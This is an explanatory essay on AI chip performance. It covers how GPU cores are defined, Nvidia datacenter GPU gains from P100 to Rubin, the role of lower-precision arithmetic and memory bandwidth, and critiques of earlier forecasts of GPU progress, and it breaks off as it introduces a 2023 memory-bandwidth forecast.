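Language models are hard to cache. To generate each token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip reads nearly all of a standard model's weights, the numbers learned in training. If the cache can't hold all the weights, the chip tends to overwrite each one before needing it again, so doubling the cache helps little until the whole model fits. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each weight for all of them before moving on.

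Some AI processors therefore store the weights in SRAM instead of using it as a cache. Cerebras makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, with 48 KB of SRAM next to each small core. The company says that arithmetic circuits can commonly take in data 100 times faster than memory delivers it, so a conventional chip has to use each number about 100 times to keep those circuits busy. Memory a few tens of micrometres away can supply a new number for every operation.

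SRAM capacity limits this approach. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs 70 gigabytes. At 48 KB per core, that takes about 1.4 million cores, more than the 900,000 on one of the company's 2024 wafers. A conventional die at the 858 mm² reticle limit, filled entirely with 2 nm SRAM, would store a little over 4 gigabytes, so the same model would need about 17 such dies, with no room on them for cores. The approach makes sense where a fast response justifies using this much silicon, and it depends on SRAM density more than any other design does.

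Between Cerebras's 7 nm wafer of 2021 and its 5 nm wafer of 2024, the number of transistors rose by 54%, from 2.6 to 4 trillion. On-chip memory rose by only 10%, from 40 to 44 gigabytes, and the number of cores by 6%, from 850,000 to 900,000. Most of the additional transistors went into making each core more powerful.

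## What counts as a core in a GPU, and how GPU performance has grown

Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, the most widely used chips for AI, have developed much as Cerebras's wafers have, with most of the new transistors going into more powerful cores. Nvidia's count of thousands of "CUDA cores" obscures this. By the definition used for server processors, its newest datacenter GPU has 224 cores, up from 56 in 2016. Over the same ten years, the speed of its best chip at 16-bit arithmetic rose almost 190-fold.

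### SMs, CUDA cores and tensor cores

A GPU consists of many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) that share a cache and a connection to memory. Each SM fetches and issues its own instructions, so different SMs can run different parts of a program at the same time. Each SM contains two main kinds of arithmetic unit. A CUDA core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each clock cycle, which counts as two floating-point operations. A tensor core does the same for blocks of numbers, called matrices. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in AI models.

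A CUDA core can't fetch instructions. The SM issues each instruction to a group of 32 threads, and every thread applies it to its own data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a more flexible descendant of older parallel machines that applied one instruction to many pieces of data. This design saves a lot of control circuitry, but it works well only if the threads in a group take the same path through the program. If half take one branch and half take another, the SM runs the branches in turn, and half the threads are idle each time.

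Tensor cores save even more control circuitry. Nvidia's first version, in 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices in one cycle. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiply-adds, so the tensor core did 64 multiply-adds on 32 input numbers and used each input four times. Multiplying two 8 × 8 matrices takes 512 multiply-adds on 128 inputs and uses each input eight times. A tensor core that handles larger blocks therefore does more arithmetic for each number the SM fetches and each instruction it issues.

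Each SM in Nvidia's H100 keeps up to 64 groups of threads in progress, so that some can compute while others wait for memory. It has four schedulers, each of which issues instructions for one group at a time. Suppose a group computes for 30 cycles and then waits 450 cycles for data. On its own, it would keep a scheduler busy 6% of the time. With 16 such groups per scheduler, one is always ready to compute. Switching between groups takes almost no time, because the SM keeps the working data of all 64 on the chip. A CPU core, by contrast, spends much of its area on cache and on circuits that look ahead in one or two streams of instructions.

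The SM is therefore the fair counterpart of a CPU core, and a CUDA core corresponds to one lane of a CPU core's vector unit, the part that applies an instruction to several numbers at once. Two of Nvidia's own chips show how much the choice of unit matters. In January 2026, Nvidia described the Vera CPU as having 88 cores with six 128-bit vector units each, and the Rubin GPU as having 224 SMs. A 128-bit unit handles four 32-bit numbers, so each Vera core has 24 lanes. If each Rubin SM has 128 CUDA cores, as in the previous generation, the comparison is as follows:

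| Unit | Vera CPU | Rubin GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that issue their own instructions | 88 cores | 224 SMs | 2.5 |
| Lanes for 32-bit arithmetic | 2,112 | about 28,700 CUDA cores | 14 |

Rubin has about 330 times as many CUDA cores as Vera has CPU cores, but the two kinds of core are different things. An SM isn't exactly equivalent to a CPU core either. It does far more arithmetic per cycle but runs any single thread much more slowly, so the serial part of a program usually stays on the CPU.

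Core counts aren't comparable between GPU makers. AMD's counterpart to the SM is the compute unit, and Intel's is the Xe core. AMD's "stream processors" are roughly equivalent to CUDA cores, but each of Intel's "vector engines" is 512 bits wide and does the work of a group of CUDA cores, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out.

### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs since 2016

The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second. FP32 speeds are for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on CUDA cores. FP16 speeds are for the fastest 16-bit arithmetic on each chip, which tensor cores have done since 2017, and are for dense matrices. Nvidia often quotes figures up to twice as high for sparse matrices, in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero.

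| GPU | Process | Dies | SMs | CUDA cores | FP32 | Dense FP16 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | 16 nm | 1 | 56 | 3,584 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 300 W |
| V100, 2017 | 12 nm | 1 | 80 | 5,120 | 15.7 | 125 | 300 W |
| A100, 2020 | 7 nm | 1 | 108 | 6,912 | 19.5 | 312 | 400 W |
| H100, 2022 | 4N (5 nm class) | 1 | 132 | 16,896 | 67 | 989 | 700 W |
| B300, 2025 | 4NP (5 nm class) | 2 | 160 | 20,480 | 80 | 2,250 | 1,100–1,400 W |
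| Rubin, 2026 | 3 nm | 2 | 224 | about 28,700 | 130 | 4,000 | 1,800–2,300 W |

Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs that Nvidia lists as available now. Rubin's power draw is less certain. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists two settings, about 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt datacenter implies 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including the other equipment, which is consistent with either setting. For the B300, Del Sozzo and colleagues use 1,100 watts, based on Nvidia's eight-GPU server board, while Introl's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300* gives 1,400 watts for the version that Nvidia pairs with its own CPU.

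A GPU can ship with fewer working SMs than its design includes. The complete H100 die has 144 SMs, but Nvidia sells it with 132 or 114 of them working. Nvidia describes the B300 design as having 160 SMs, but shipped chips may have fewer.

CUDA core counts are a poor measure of progress, even among Nvidia GPUs. The H100 has 2.4 times as many CUDA cores as the A100 but only 22% more SMs, because Nvidia doubled the CUDA cores in each SM from 64 to 128. Tensor core counts are even less informative. The V100 had 640 tensor cores in 2017, and the B300 also has 640 but is 18 times as fast at FP16.

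The number of SMs per GPU quadrupled from the P100 to Rubin, doubling every five years on average. One of the two doublings came from putting a second die in the package. The number of SMs per die doubled only once, from 56 to 112, over three process generations (16 nm to 7, 5 and 3 nm). If it had doubled in every generation, it would have reached 448.

Nvidia can't easily make each die larger. It describes the two dies in its Blackwell GPUs, which include the B300, as limited by the reticle. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm², also close to that limit. It adds that Nvidia had planned a four-die version but, according to unofficial reports, cancelled it because of technical problems. Nvidia sold boards with two GPU dies as early as 2012, but a slow switch connected them. Blackwell's link between dies carries 10 terabytes per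 second, enough for programs to treat the pair as one GPU.

### Where the FP16 speed came from

A GPU's peak speed is the product of three numbers:

speed = SMs × clock frequency × operations per SM per cycle

Nvidia (2022) used these factors to explain the H100's gain over the A100 when it announced the chip. The number of SMs rose by a factor of 1.22, the clock by about 1.3, and the operations each SM completes per cycle by 2, which multiply to about 3.2. The shipped chip matches these figures. The A100's 312 trillion operations per second at 1.41 GHz come to 2,048 per SM per cycle, while the H100's tensor cores do 4,096 per SM per cycle at 1.83 GHz. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, the extra operations per SM account for 60% of the gain, the faster clock for 23% and the additional SMs for 17%.

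The same method works for the other generations, though Rubin's clock has to be inferred. In the earlier chips, the number of operations per SM per cycle was always a power of two. For Rubin, 4,096 operations would require a clock of 4.4 GHz, and 16,384 would require 1.1 GHz. The power of two between them, 8,192, implies 2.18 GHz, which is close to the 2.27 GHz implied by the chip's FP32 speed.

| Step | SMs | Clock | Operations per SM per cycle | Total |
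|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 4 | 5.9 |
| V100 to A100 | 1.35 | 0.92 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A100 to H100 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 2 | 3.2 |
| H100 to Rubin | 1.70 | 1.19 | 2 | 4.0 |
| P100 to Rubin | 4.0 | 1.47 | 32 | 189 |

FP16 speed thus doubled 7.6 times in the ten years from the P100 to Rubin. Five of those doublings came from more operations per SM per cycle, two from more SMs and 0.6 from a faster clock. Adding SMs alone would have made Rubin four times as fast as the P100. The largest single step came in 2017, when tensor cores quadrupled FP16 operations per SM per cycle within a year.

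Moore's law still accounts for much of this growth. The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors, and Nvidia gives 336 billion for Rubin, 22 times as many. The count doubled every 2.2 years per package, or every 2.9 years per die. Transistors per SM rose from about 270 million to 1.5 billion, a factor of 5.5, while FP16 operations per SM per cycle rose by a factor of 32. Operations grew faster because the transistors were used for matrix arithmetic instead of other functions. Engineers proposed the same strategy of specialised circuits for dark silicon, but the matrix circuits are in constant use in AI work.

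Nvidia gave up gains in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which scientific simulations often need. By Nvidia's figures, ordinary FP64 speed was 34 trillion operations per second in the H100's generation (2022), 40 in Blackwell and 33 in Rubin. A climate model that can't use tensor cores therefore has no higher peak FP64 speed on Rubin than on the H100, though Rubin's faster memory may still help.

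These are all peak speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia calculates them at the boost clock, which a GPU can hold only for a limited time before it exceeds its power budget or gets too hot. A program that leaves the tensor cores waiting for data will run even further below peak speed.

### The gain from lower precision

Nvidia has also increased speed by using fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits halves the memory and bandwidth each number needs, and it makes multipliers much smaller, so more of them fit on the same silicon. The H100 introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8) to Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, at twice the speed of FP16. Nvidia advertised the H100 as about six times as fast as the A100, but that figure includes the factor of two from FP8, so programs that can't use FP8 would gain only about a factor of three.

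Floating-point formats divide their bits between a sign, an exponent that sets the range and a mantissa that sets the precision. One of the H100's two FP8 formats has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and the other has five and two, which gives a wider range but less precision. Software on the H100 switches between 8-bit and 16-bit formats from layer to layer of an AI model, because rounding affects some calculations more than others.

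The B300 and Rubin are designed for 4-bit numbers (FP4). Nvidia lists these dense speeds for Rubin:

| Precision | Trillion operations per second | Relative to FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 4,000 | 1 |
| FP8 | 17,500 | 4.4 |
| FP4 | 35,000 | 8.75 |

Nvidia also advertises 50,000 for FP4, but its product page labels that figure as a sparse specification.

If speed rose only in proportion to the saving in bits, FP4 would be four times as fast as FP16. The remaining factor of 2.2 means Nvidia gave the low-precision formats more circuitry than FP16. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* describes one of the changes. When a tensor core multiplies two matrices, it computes each entry of the result by summing products along a dimension the matrices share. Rubin's tensor cores process twice as much of that dimension at a time, so they need half as many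 passes. This seems to benefit mainly the low-precision formats. From the B300 to Rubin, FP8 speed per SM rose by a factor of 2.8, while FP16 speed per SM rose by a factor of only 1.3, and a faster clock could explain the FP16 gain.

Speedups from lowering precision will run out. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. If each one doubled speed, together they would add at most a factor of four, even if AI models still worked at that precision. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Formats this narrow already depend on scale factors shared by blocks of numbers, and converting data into them takes extra work that becomes harder to get right as precision falls. Nvidia could still shift more circuitry from FP16 to FP4 without changing the number of bits, but those gains will also end when little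 FP16 circuitry is left to convert.

### Trends across 102 GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured longer trends using 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, Y = α × e^(βt), where t is the year, to each characteristic. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. They did this for all the GPUs and for a subset of 18, the fastest chip of each year with a known price.

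| Doubling time in years | Fastest chip of each year | All 102 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Memory size | 2.66 | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.68 | 3.41 |
| Launch price | 3.39 | 5.03 |
| Power | 8.45 | 15 |

FP16 speed grew by 69% a year in the fastest chips, well above the 41% a year needed to double every two years. Buyers paid for part of this gain, since launch prices in the smaller set rose from $1,300 to as much as $55,000 before adjusting for inflation. Across all GPUs with a known price, FP16 speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, doubling about every two years. The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia doesn't publish retail prices for its best GPUs and large customers negotiate, so the team had to leave about a third of the chips out of its per-dollar calculations.

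The doubling time of 1.32 years includes some gains that can't recur. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit (FP16) arithmetic before 2016, so the data use the FP32 speed of earlier chips as their FP16 speed. FP16 hardware doubled the figure in 2016, and tensor cores quadrupled it a year later. Between the first chip in the data and the B300, speed rose by a factor of about 6,400, or 12.6 doublings in 18 years. Without the three doublings from those two steps, the doubling time would have been about 1.9 years, close to the pace of Moore's law.

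FP16 speed rose 32-fold from the V100 in 2017 to Rubin in 2026, a doubling time of 1.8 years. It doubled only twice in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. If it had kept doubling every 1.32 years after the H100, a 2026 GPU would reach about 8,000 trillion FP16 operations per second, twice Rubin's speed. But a customer who moves from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin gets nearly 18 times the speed, more than the roughly eightfold gain the trend implies.

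Del Sozzo and colleagues left out FP8 and FP4, reasoning that speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so FP16 trends would also apply to lower precisions. That doubling pattern held for the H100 but does not hold for Rubin. FP16 is therefore becoming a less reliable measure of how fast AI chips are improving, and the same chip can look disappointing or very impressive depending on which lower precision is used.

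### Why estimates of GPU progress differ

Two earlier studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, from 2023 and 2024, found much slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Epoch AI's rates at 36% a year for FP16 and 28% for FP32, compared with 62% and 51% for their own full set of GPUs. They give two reasons for the gap. Epoch AI covered 170 devices from several makers, so rarely used chips influenced the trend as much as the dominant ones. It also tracked tensor cores and ordinary arithmetic units separately, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues switched to tensor-core speeds once chips had them.

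Joining the two series counts the jump from one type of unit to the other as part of the growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend this because both types compete for the same area on the chip, and the joined series does reflect what buyers of Nvidia's GPUs gained. But a forecast that extends it assumes that another invention as valuable as the tensor core will come along. Forecasting from separate series avoids that assumption but leaves out any such invention that does arrive. The two groups also disagree less about price-performance, where their FP32 rates are 31% and 30% a year.

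Estimates from other groups differ even more. The economist Martin Baily and his colleagues found that speed grew by 23% a year in a database that includes laptop and gaming GPUs and mostly omits tensor cores. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is at the other extreme. In 2024 he presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second in FP16 to 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparse matrices, a doubling time of 0.8 years. With dense FP16 throughout, the gain is about 120-fold, and the remaining factor of nearly nine comes from lower precision and sparsity.

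### Arithmetic has outgrown memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed over the period of the study. Nvidia's main remedy was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed next to the GPU in the same package. The first Nvidia datacenter GPU with HBM, in 2016, had a memory bandwidth of 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the best memory in the previous generation. Even so, the ratio of FP16 speed to memory bandwidth in the fastest chips grew by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years.

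Lower precision complicates the comparison, because the same memory bandwidth then carries more numbers. A useful measure is how many operations the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. The table uses the lowest floating-point precision each chip supports in hardware.

| GPU | Precision | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Operations per number fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
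| P100 | FP16 | 0.73 | 58 |
| V100 | FP16 | 0.9 | 278 |
| A100 | FP16 | 2.0 | 306 |
| H100 | FP8 | 3.35 | 591 |
| B300 | FP4 | 8.0 | 938 |
| Rubin | FP4 | 19.2 | 911 |

The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth grew about 16-fold in a decade, but it stopped widening in the newest generation. Rubin's bandwidth is 2.4 times that of the B300, slightly more than its gain in FP4 speed. Nvidia gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second in January 2026, but now lists 19.2 on its product page. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect a shortage of memory chips to widen the gap again.

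How much this matters depends on how often a program reuses each number it loads from memory. A language model generating text for one user needs only two operations per weight, so an H100 working in FP8 would use about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic speed. It would have to serve about 300 users at once before arithmetic became the limit. Rubin in FP4 would need about 450, even before counting the memory traffic for each user's conversation. Training reuses weights across many thousands of tokens, so it comes much closer to peak speed and benefits more from faster tensor cores.

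## Forecasts of AI chip performance built on core counts

Nvidia's 2026 datacenter GPU, Rubin, has four times as many SMs as the P100 of 2016, eight times as many CUDA cores and 189 times the FP16 speed. A forecast of AI hardware therefore depends heavily on which of these trends it extends. Several forecasters extended core counts, or adopted limits that engineers had worked out for multicore processors.

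### Multicore limits as an AI question

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI that surpasses human abilities, interviewed Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, first author of the dark-silicon projections. Forecasts of when such AI might arrive often assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its historical rate, so a slower decline in price would push the dates back. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked how dark silicon threatened the trend and what might keep computations per dollar rising.

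In MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Esmaeilzadeh converts his projections into annual rates. Adding cores would make processors 7.9 times as fast in ten years under very optimistic assumptions (23% a year) and 3.7 times as fast under realistic ones (14% a year). Doubling performance every two years would take 41% a year. But the 23% figure doesn't fit the dates in his model. The 7.9-fold gain comes from the roadmap scenario, in which the 8 nm process arrives in 2024, 16 years after the 2008 baseline. Spread over 16 years, that gain is 14% a year.

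Esmaeilzadeh thought economics might stop progress before physics did. He said that people buy new computers because the new ones are better, not because the old ones run out like paper towels. If designers can't use extra transistors, nobody has much reason to pay for the next manufacturing process. AI has removed that worry for now, since buyers have accepted much higher prices for faster GPUs.

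Esmaeilzadeh named specialised hardware and approximate computing as ways forward. Approximate computing accepts some error in exchange for speed and lower energy use. AI chips have since gained most of their speed from closely related methods, namely tensor cores and low-precision numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per watt grew by 55% a year in the fastest Nvidia GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Speed per watt is the right measure here because Esmaeilzadeh assumed a fixed power budget.

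Ordinary arithmetic improved much less. From the P100 to Rubin, FP32 speed per watt on CUDA cores rose from 35 billion operations per second to between 57 and 72 billion, depending on Rubin's power setting. That is at most about a doubling in ten years. The comparison slightly understates Rubin's improvement, because its power budget also has to cover its tensor cores and much faster memory. Still, Esmaeilzadeh was roughly right about general-purpose hardware, and he also identified the kinds of hardware that would escape the slowdown.

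### The 2022 regression on cores and process size

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu used core counts to forecast how fast GPUs could become if transistors stopped shrinking at about the size of an atom. Their data covered 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They measured performance as peak FP32 speed without tensor cores, and they counted cores as GPU makers do, so an Nvidia "core" here is a CUDA core.

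Hobbhahn and Besiroglu began with 21 properties that might predict a GPU's speed. They dropped those that correlated weakly with speed, changed erratically over time or had no clear causal link to speed. They also removed the transistor count, reasoning that it is a consequence of smaller transistors. Six properties remained, and they compared models with different combinations of them:

| Properties in the model | Share of the variation in speed explained |
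|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 47.5% |
| Process size | 50.8% |
| Memory clock | 56.5% |
| Memory size | 72.9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 80.2% |
| Cores | 93.6% |
| Cores and process size | 95.0% |
| All six | 96.8% |

They chose the model with cores and process size, because the other four properties added little and a statistical test that penalises complexity favoured the smaller model:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log10(cores) − 0.397 × log10(process size in nm)

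Under this formula, doubling the cores at the same process size makes a GPU 1.89 times as fast (2^0.919). Halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it 1.32 times as fast (2^0.397).

Two more fits describe how the inputs change over time. The logarithm of the core count rose by 0.1113 a year, which means a doubling every 2.70 years. The logarithm of the process size fell by 0.0633 a year, a halving every 4.76 years. Multiplying these rates by the coefficients gives the contribution of each to annual growth:

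- Cores contribute 0.919 × 0.1113 = 0.102.
- Process size contributes 0.397 × 0.0633 = 0.025.

The total of 0.127 corresponds to growth of 34% a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years. Cores account for 80% of it.

That share is less informative than it looks. Manufacturers don't measure peak FP32 speed. They calculate it, and since each CUDA core does two operations per clock cycle, the formula for an Nvidia GPU is

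FP32 speed = 2 × CUDA cores × clock frequency

The core count is therefore part of the definition of what the model predicts. It also varies far more between GPUs than clock frequency does, so almost any large set of GPUs would give a coefficient near 1 and a close fit. Process size is probably largely a proxy for clock frequency, since the two have a correlation of −0.60 in the data. The regression mostly recovers how manufacturers calculate peak speed and is much weaker evidence about what will make future GPUs faster.

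### Cores, shrinking and die size

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu warn against interpreting their regression causally, because the number of cores and the process size are correlated (−0.64). Smaller transistors are the main reason a die has room for more cores, so the regression counts speed gains made possible by smaller transistors as an effect of core count.

Suppose a new process doubles transistor density and the designer uses all the extra room for cores. The formula adds 15% to the speed because process size falls to about 0.7 of its old value, and 89% because the core count doubles. The designer would have had neither gain without the new process. Cores could therefore account for 80% of the fitted growth even if shrinking transistors had caused all of it, and in that case core growth would stop soon after the shrinking did.

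Epoch AI argues that core counts grew faster than shrinking transistors alone can explain. It estimates that the square of the process size, a stand-in for transistor area, halved every 3.23 years, while core counts doubled every 2.70 years. But the 3.23-year figure is inconsistent with the rest of the model, in which process size halves every 4.76 years. The square would then halve in half that time, or 2.38 years. At that rate, shrinking could explain an even faster rise in core counts than the one observed.

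The conclusion is still probably right, because process size exaggerates how fast density has risen. The nominal process size fell from 16 nm for the P100 to 3 nm for Rubin. If those were real lengths, density would have risen by a factor of 28. It actually rose by a factor of 8.4, from about 25 million to about 210 million transistors per square millimetre.

Epoch AI's other figures allow a better estimate. The number of transistors per GPU doubled every 2.68 years, which is 3.7 doublings in a decade. The average die area roughly doubled over a decade, accounting for one of those doublings and leaving 2.7 for density, or one every 3.7 years. Cores doubled every 2.70 years, so density explains most of their growth and larger dies explain the rest. The largest GPU dies are now close to the reticle limit, so they have little room left to grow.

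### The forecast of a plateau

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu added two limits to turn the trends into a forecast. One is how small transistors can get. They set a hard floor of 0.7 nm, the width of the thinnest part of a laboratory transistor built in 2020. They treated the true limit as uncertain but most likely below 3 nm, with a median of 1.5 nm.

The other limit is the size of the smallest useful core. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a die by building each from fewer transistors. GPUs in the dataset had between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and those that researchers used for large AI experiments had between about 2.6 and 12 million. The assumed minimum has a median of about 1.35 million transistors per core.

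Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then simulated 1,000 futures for the fastest GPUs, each with its own limits and rate of growth in core count. In every run, speed follows the historical trend until transistors stop shrinking, rises more slowly until cores stop shrinking too, and then stays flat. The median dates for these limits are about 2030 for transistors and 2033 for cores. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 5 to 50 times the FP32 speed of the 2020 A100 (about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s).

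The first date follows from the process trend. Going from 7 nm in 2020 to 1.5 nm takes 2.2 halvings, which at 4.76 years each ends in late 2030. But this compares a physical limit with a process label. TSMC plans a process for 2028 called A14, for 14 ångströms or 1.4 nm, which is already below the median limit. Yet each transistor in TSMC's densest SRAM cell takes up about 3,500 square nanometres, the area of a square 59 nm on a side.

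Epoch AI acknowledges that process size is a made-up term, but kept the measure because it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors. Even if that dimension reaches atomic scale, the spacing between transistors, which determines density, is far larger. Manufacturers can also keep giving processes smaller names after transistors stop shrinking.

The ceiling also depends partly on the trend fed into the model, not only on physical limits. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model for the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, speed levelled off at 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15, higher than the ceiling for the fastest GPUs. They found this counterintuitive, since both should face the same limits, and explained it by the median GPU's steeper trend.

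They also left out growth in die size, partly because of Pollack's rule, by which ten times the area would bring only √10, or about 3.2, times the performance. But the rule applies to making a single core larger. A GPU with ten times the area can hold ten times as many cores of the same design, as they note in a footnote.

The paper makes a larger error when it converts the ceiling into price-performance, giving 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar over a three-year lifetime. A GPU running at 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 10^22 operations in three years, so the figure is correct only if the GPU costs one dollar. At $10,000, the range is 10^18 to 10^19 operations per dollar.

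### The formula and later GPUs

The data end in 2021, so the fairest test is to insert the core counts and process sizes of later chips. The table shows the results for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, with three earlier ones for comparison. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| GPU | CUDA cores | Process | FP32, predicted | FP32, actual | Actual ÷ predicted | FP16, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
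| P100, 2016 | 3,584 | 16 nm | 7.2 | 10.6 | 1.48 | 21.2 |
| V100, 2017 | 5,120 | 12 nm | 11.1 | 15.7 | 1.41 | 125 |
| A100, 2020 | 6,912 | 7 nm | 18.2 | 19.5 | 1.07 | 312 |
| H100, 2022 | 16,896 | 5 nm | 47 | 67 | 1.42 | 989 |
| B300, 2025 | 20,480 | 5 nm | 56 | 80 | 1.42 | 2,250 |
| Rubin, 2026 | about 28,700 | 3 nm | 94 | 130 | 1.38 | 4,000 |

The three later GPUs are about 40% faster than the formula predicts, or about 30% faster for the H100 and B300 if their process counts as 4 nm. The errors for the P100 and V100 are just as large, although both were released during the years the model covers, so the formula hasn't become less accurate since 2021. The error comes from clock frequency. For the H100, the prediction implies a clock of 1.40 GHz, while Nvidia's FP32 figure implies 1.98 GHz. The formula predicts growth much more accurately than absolute speed. It predicts a 13-fold rise in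 FP32 speed from the P100 to Rubin, and the actual rise was 12-fold.

This tests only the link from cores to speed, using core counts that nobody knew in 2022. The projected trends have held up too. Doubling the A100's core count every 2.70 years gives about 32,000 cores in 2026, and Rubin has about 28,700. The process trend gives 2.9 nm, and Rubin uses a 3 nm process. Epoch AI expected the speed of the fastest GPUs to double every 2.69 years, which gives 92 trillion operations per second, compared with Rubin's 130 trillion.

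The core-count forecast was nearly right, but for reasons mostly unrelated to the model. Almost all of the fourfold increase since the A100 came from doubling the CUDA cores in each SM and adding a second die, neither of which the model includes.

It is too early to test the plateau, but two parts of the forecast already look doubtful. Rubin's 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s exceeds the low end of the predicted range for the ceiling, although each of its dies is still below that level. Cores have also grown, from 4.3 million transistors per CUDA core in the P100 to 11.7 million in Rubin, whereas the model's last phase of growth depends on them becoming much smaller. At the assumed minimum of 1.35 million transistors per core, Rubin's transistors would be enough for about 250,000 cores, but Nvidia evidently sees better uses for them than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

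### Why FP32 forecasts miss AI performance

The model leaves out most of those uses. The P100's peak FP16 speed was twice its FP32 speed. Rubin's peak FP16 speed is 31 times its FP32 speed, and its FP4 speed is 269 times. Applying Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.69 years to the A100's FP16 speed in 2020 would have given a forecast of about 1,460 trillion operations per second for 2026. Rubin does 4,000 trillion in FP16, and 35,000 trillion for users who can work with 4-bit numbers.

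Tensor cores existed for four of the years the data cover, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left them out by choice. Including them would have broken the close relationship between core counts and speed, because a tensor core's output can double without any change in the number of cores. The close fit comes partly from choosing a quantity that core counts determine. The paper states clearly that it applies only to GPUs of the existing type and leaves out specialised hardware and 3D designs, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought might modify or replace that type.

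An earlier series of forum posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*, concluded that Moore's law is of very little use for forecasting the performance of AI hardware, because changes in chip design can raise performance much faster than transistor counts. It drew on work by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, who divide applications between a fast lane, where demand is high enough and calculations are regular enough to get specialised chips, and a slow lane, where applications depend on general-purpose processors. The series placed AI in the fast lane. Epoch AI's model still works for hardware closer to the slow lane.

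Stacking and multi-die packages make future chips harder to forecast. The formula works for an existing chip if the forecaster enters all the cores in its package. Forecasting a future chip also requires predicting how many dies or layers manufacturers will combine, and past trends in core counts and process sizes are little help with that. The formula also leaves out memory bandwidth. This did little harm to the fit, because bandwidth rose along with core counts in the data (a correlation of 0.85). But if a future GPU had many more cores and the same memory bandwidth, its peak speed would be higher and many AI programs would run hardly any faster on it.

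### How much room is left for transistors

Other writers thought the limits were further off. In a 2021 essay cited in Epoch AI's paper, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that transistor density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold. The 20-fold figure is the increase from about 50 million transistors per square millimetre in Nvidia's 2020 GPUs to the roughly one billion that the industry's roadmap implied for 2028. Any increase beyond that depends on stacking transistors in layers without losing too much space to wiring and power supply.

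Veedrac argues that another warning about the end of density scaling deserves some scepticism unless it comes with better reasons, because density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century while experts repeatedly announced that the trend was about to end. Veedrac also points out that a stack of 100 layers, each 30 by 30 mm and as dense as the roadmap's 2028 chips, would hold nearly 100 trillion transistors in a block 4 mm thick. Even this chip would be far from atomic limits, with about two billion atoms per transistor.

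So far, density has risen more slowly than the roadmap implied. Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, 4.2 times the 2020 figure, a doubling every 2.9 years. TSMC claims density gains of 15% and then 20% for its next two processes, which would bring a similar chip to about 290 million around 2028, less than a third of the billion that Veedrac took from the roadmap. These figures don't disprove the claim that physics leaves plenty of room, but a forecast also needs the rate at which manufacturers can use that room.

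Heat is a more serious problem for stacked logic. Rubin gives off about 110 to 145 watts per square centimetre of die, close to Bailey's limit of about 150 for ordinary cooling. A second layer of equally active circuits would take it well past that limit, and 100 layers would need a completely different way of removing heat. Veedrac suggested cooling channels inside the stack, which engineers have demonstrated, but the essay largely left energy efficiency aside. Memory produces much less heat per layer than logic and is much easier to stack, as HBM and AMD's cache dies show.

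### The memory-bandwidth forecast of 2023

The Asterisk article with the packaging forecast mentioned earlier was more pessimistic. It cited Epoch AI's regression as evidence that GPU speed comes from cores and process size, and expected transistors to stop shrinking within a decade. It also claimed that memory bandwidth could limit the growth of AI training well before then.

The article started from an identity:

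training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

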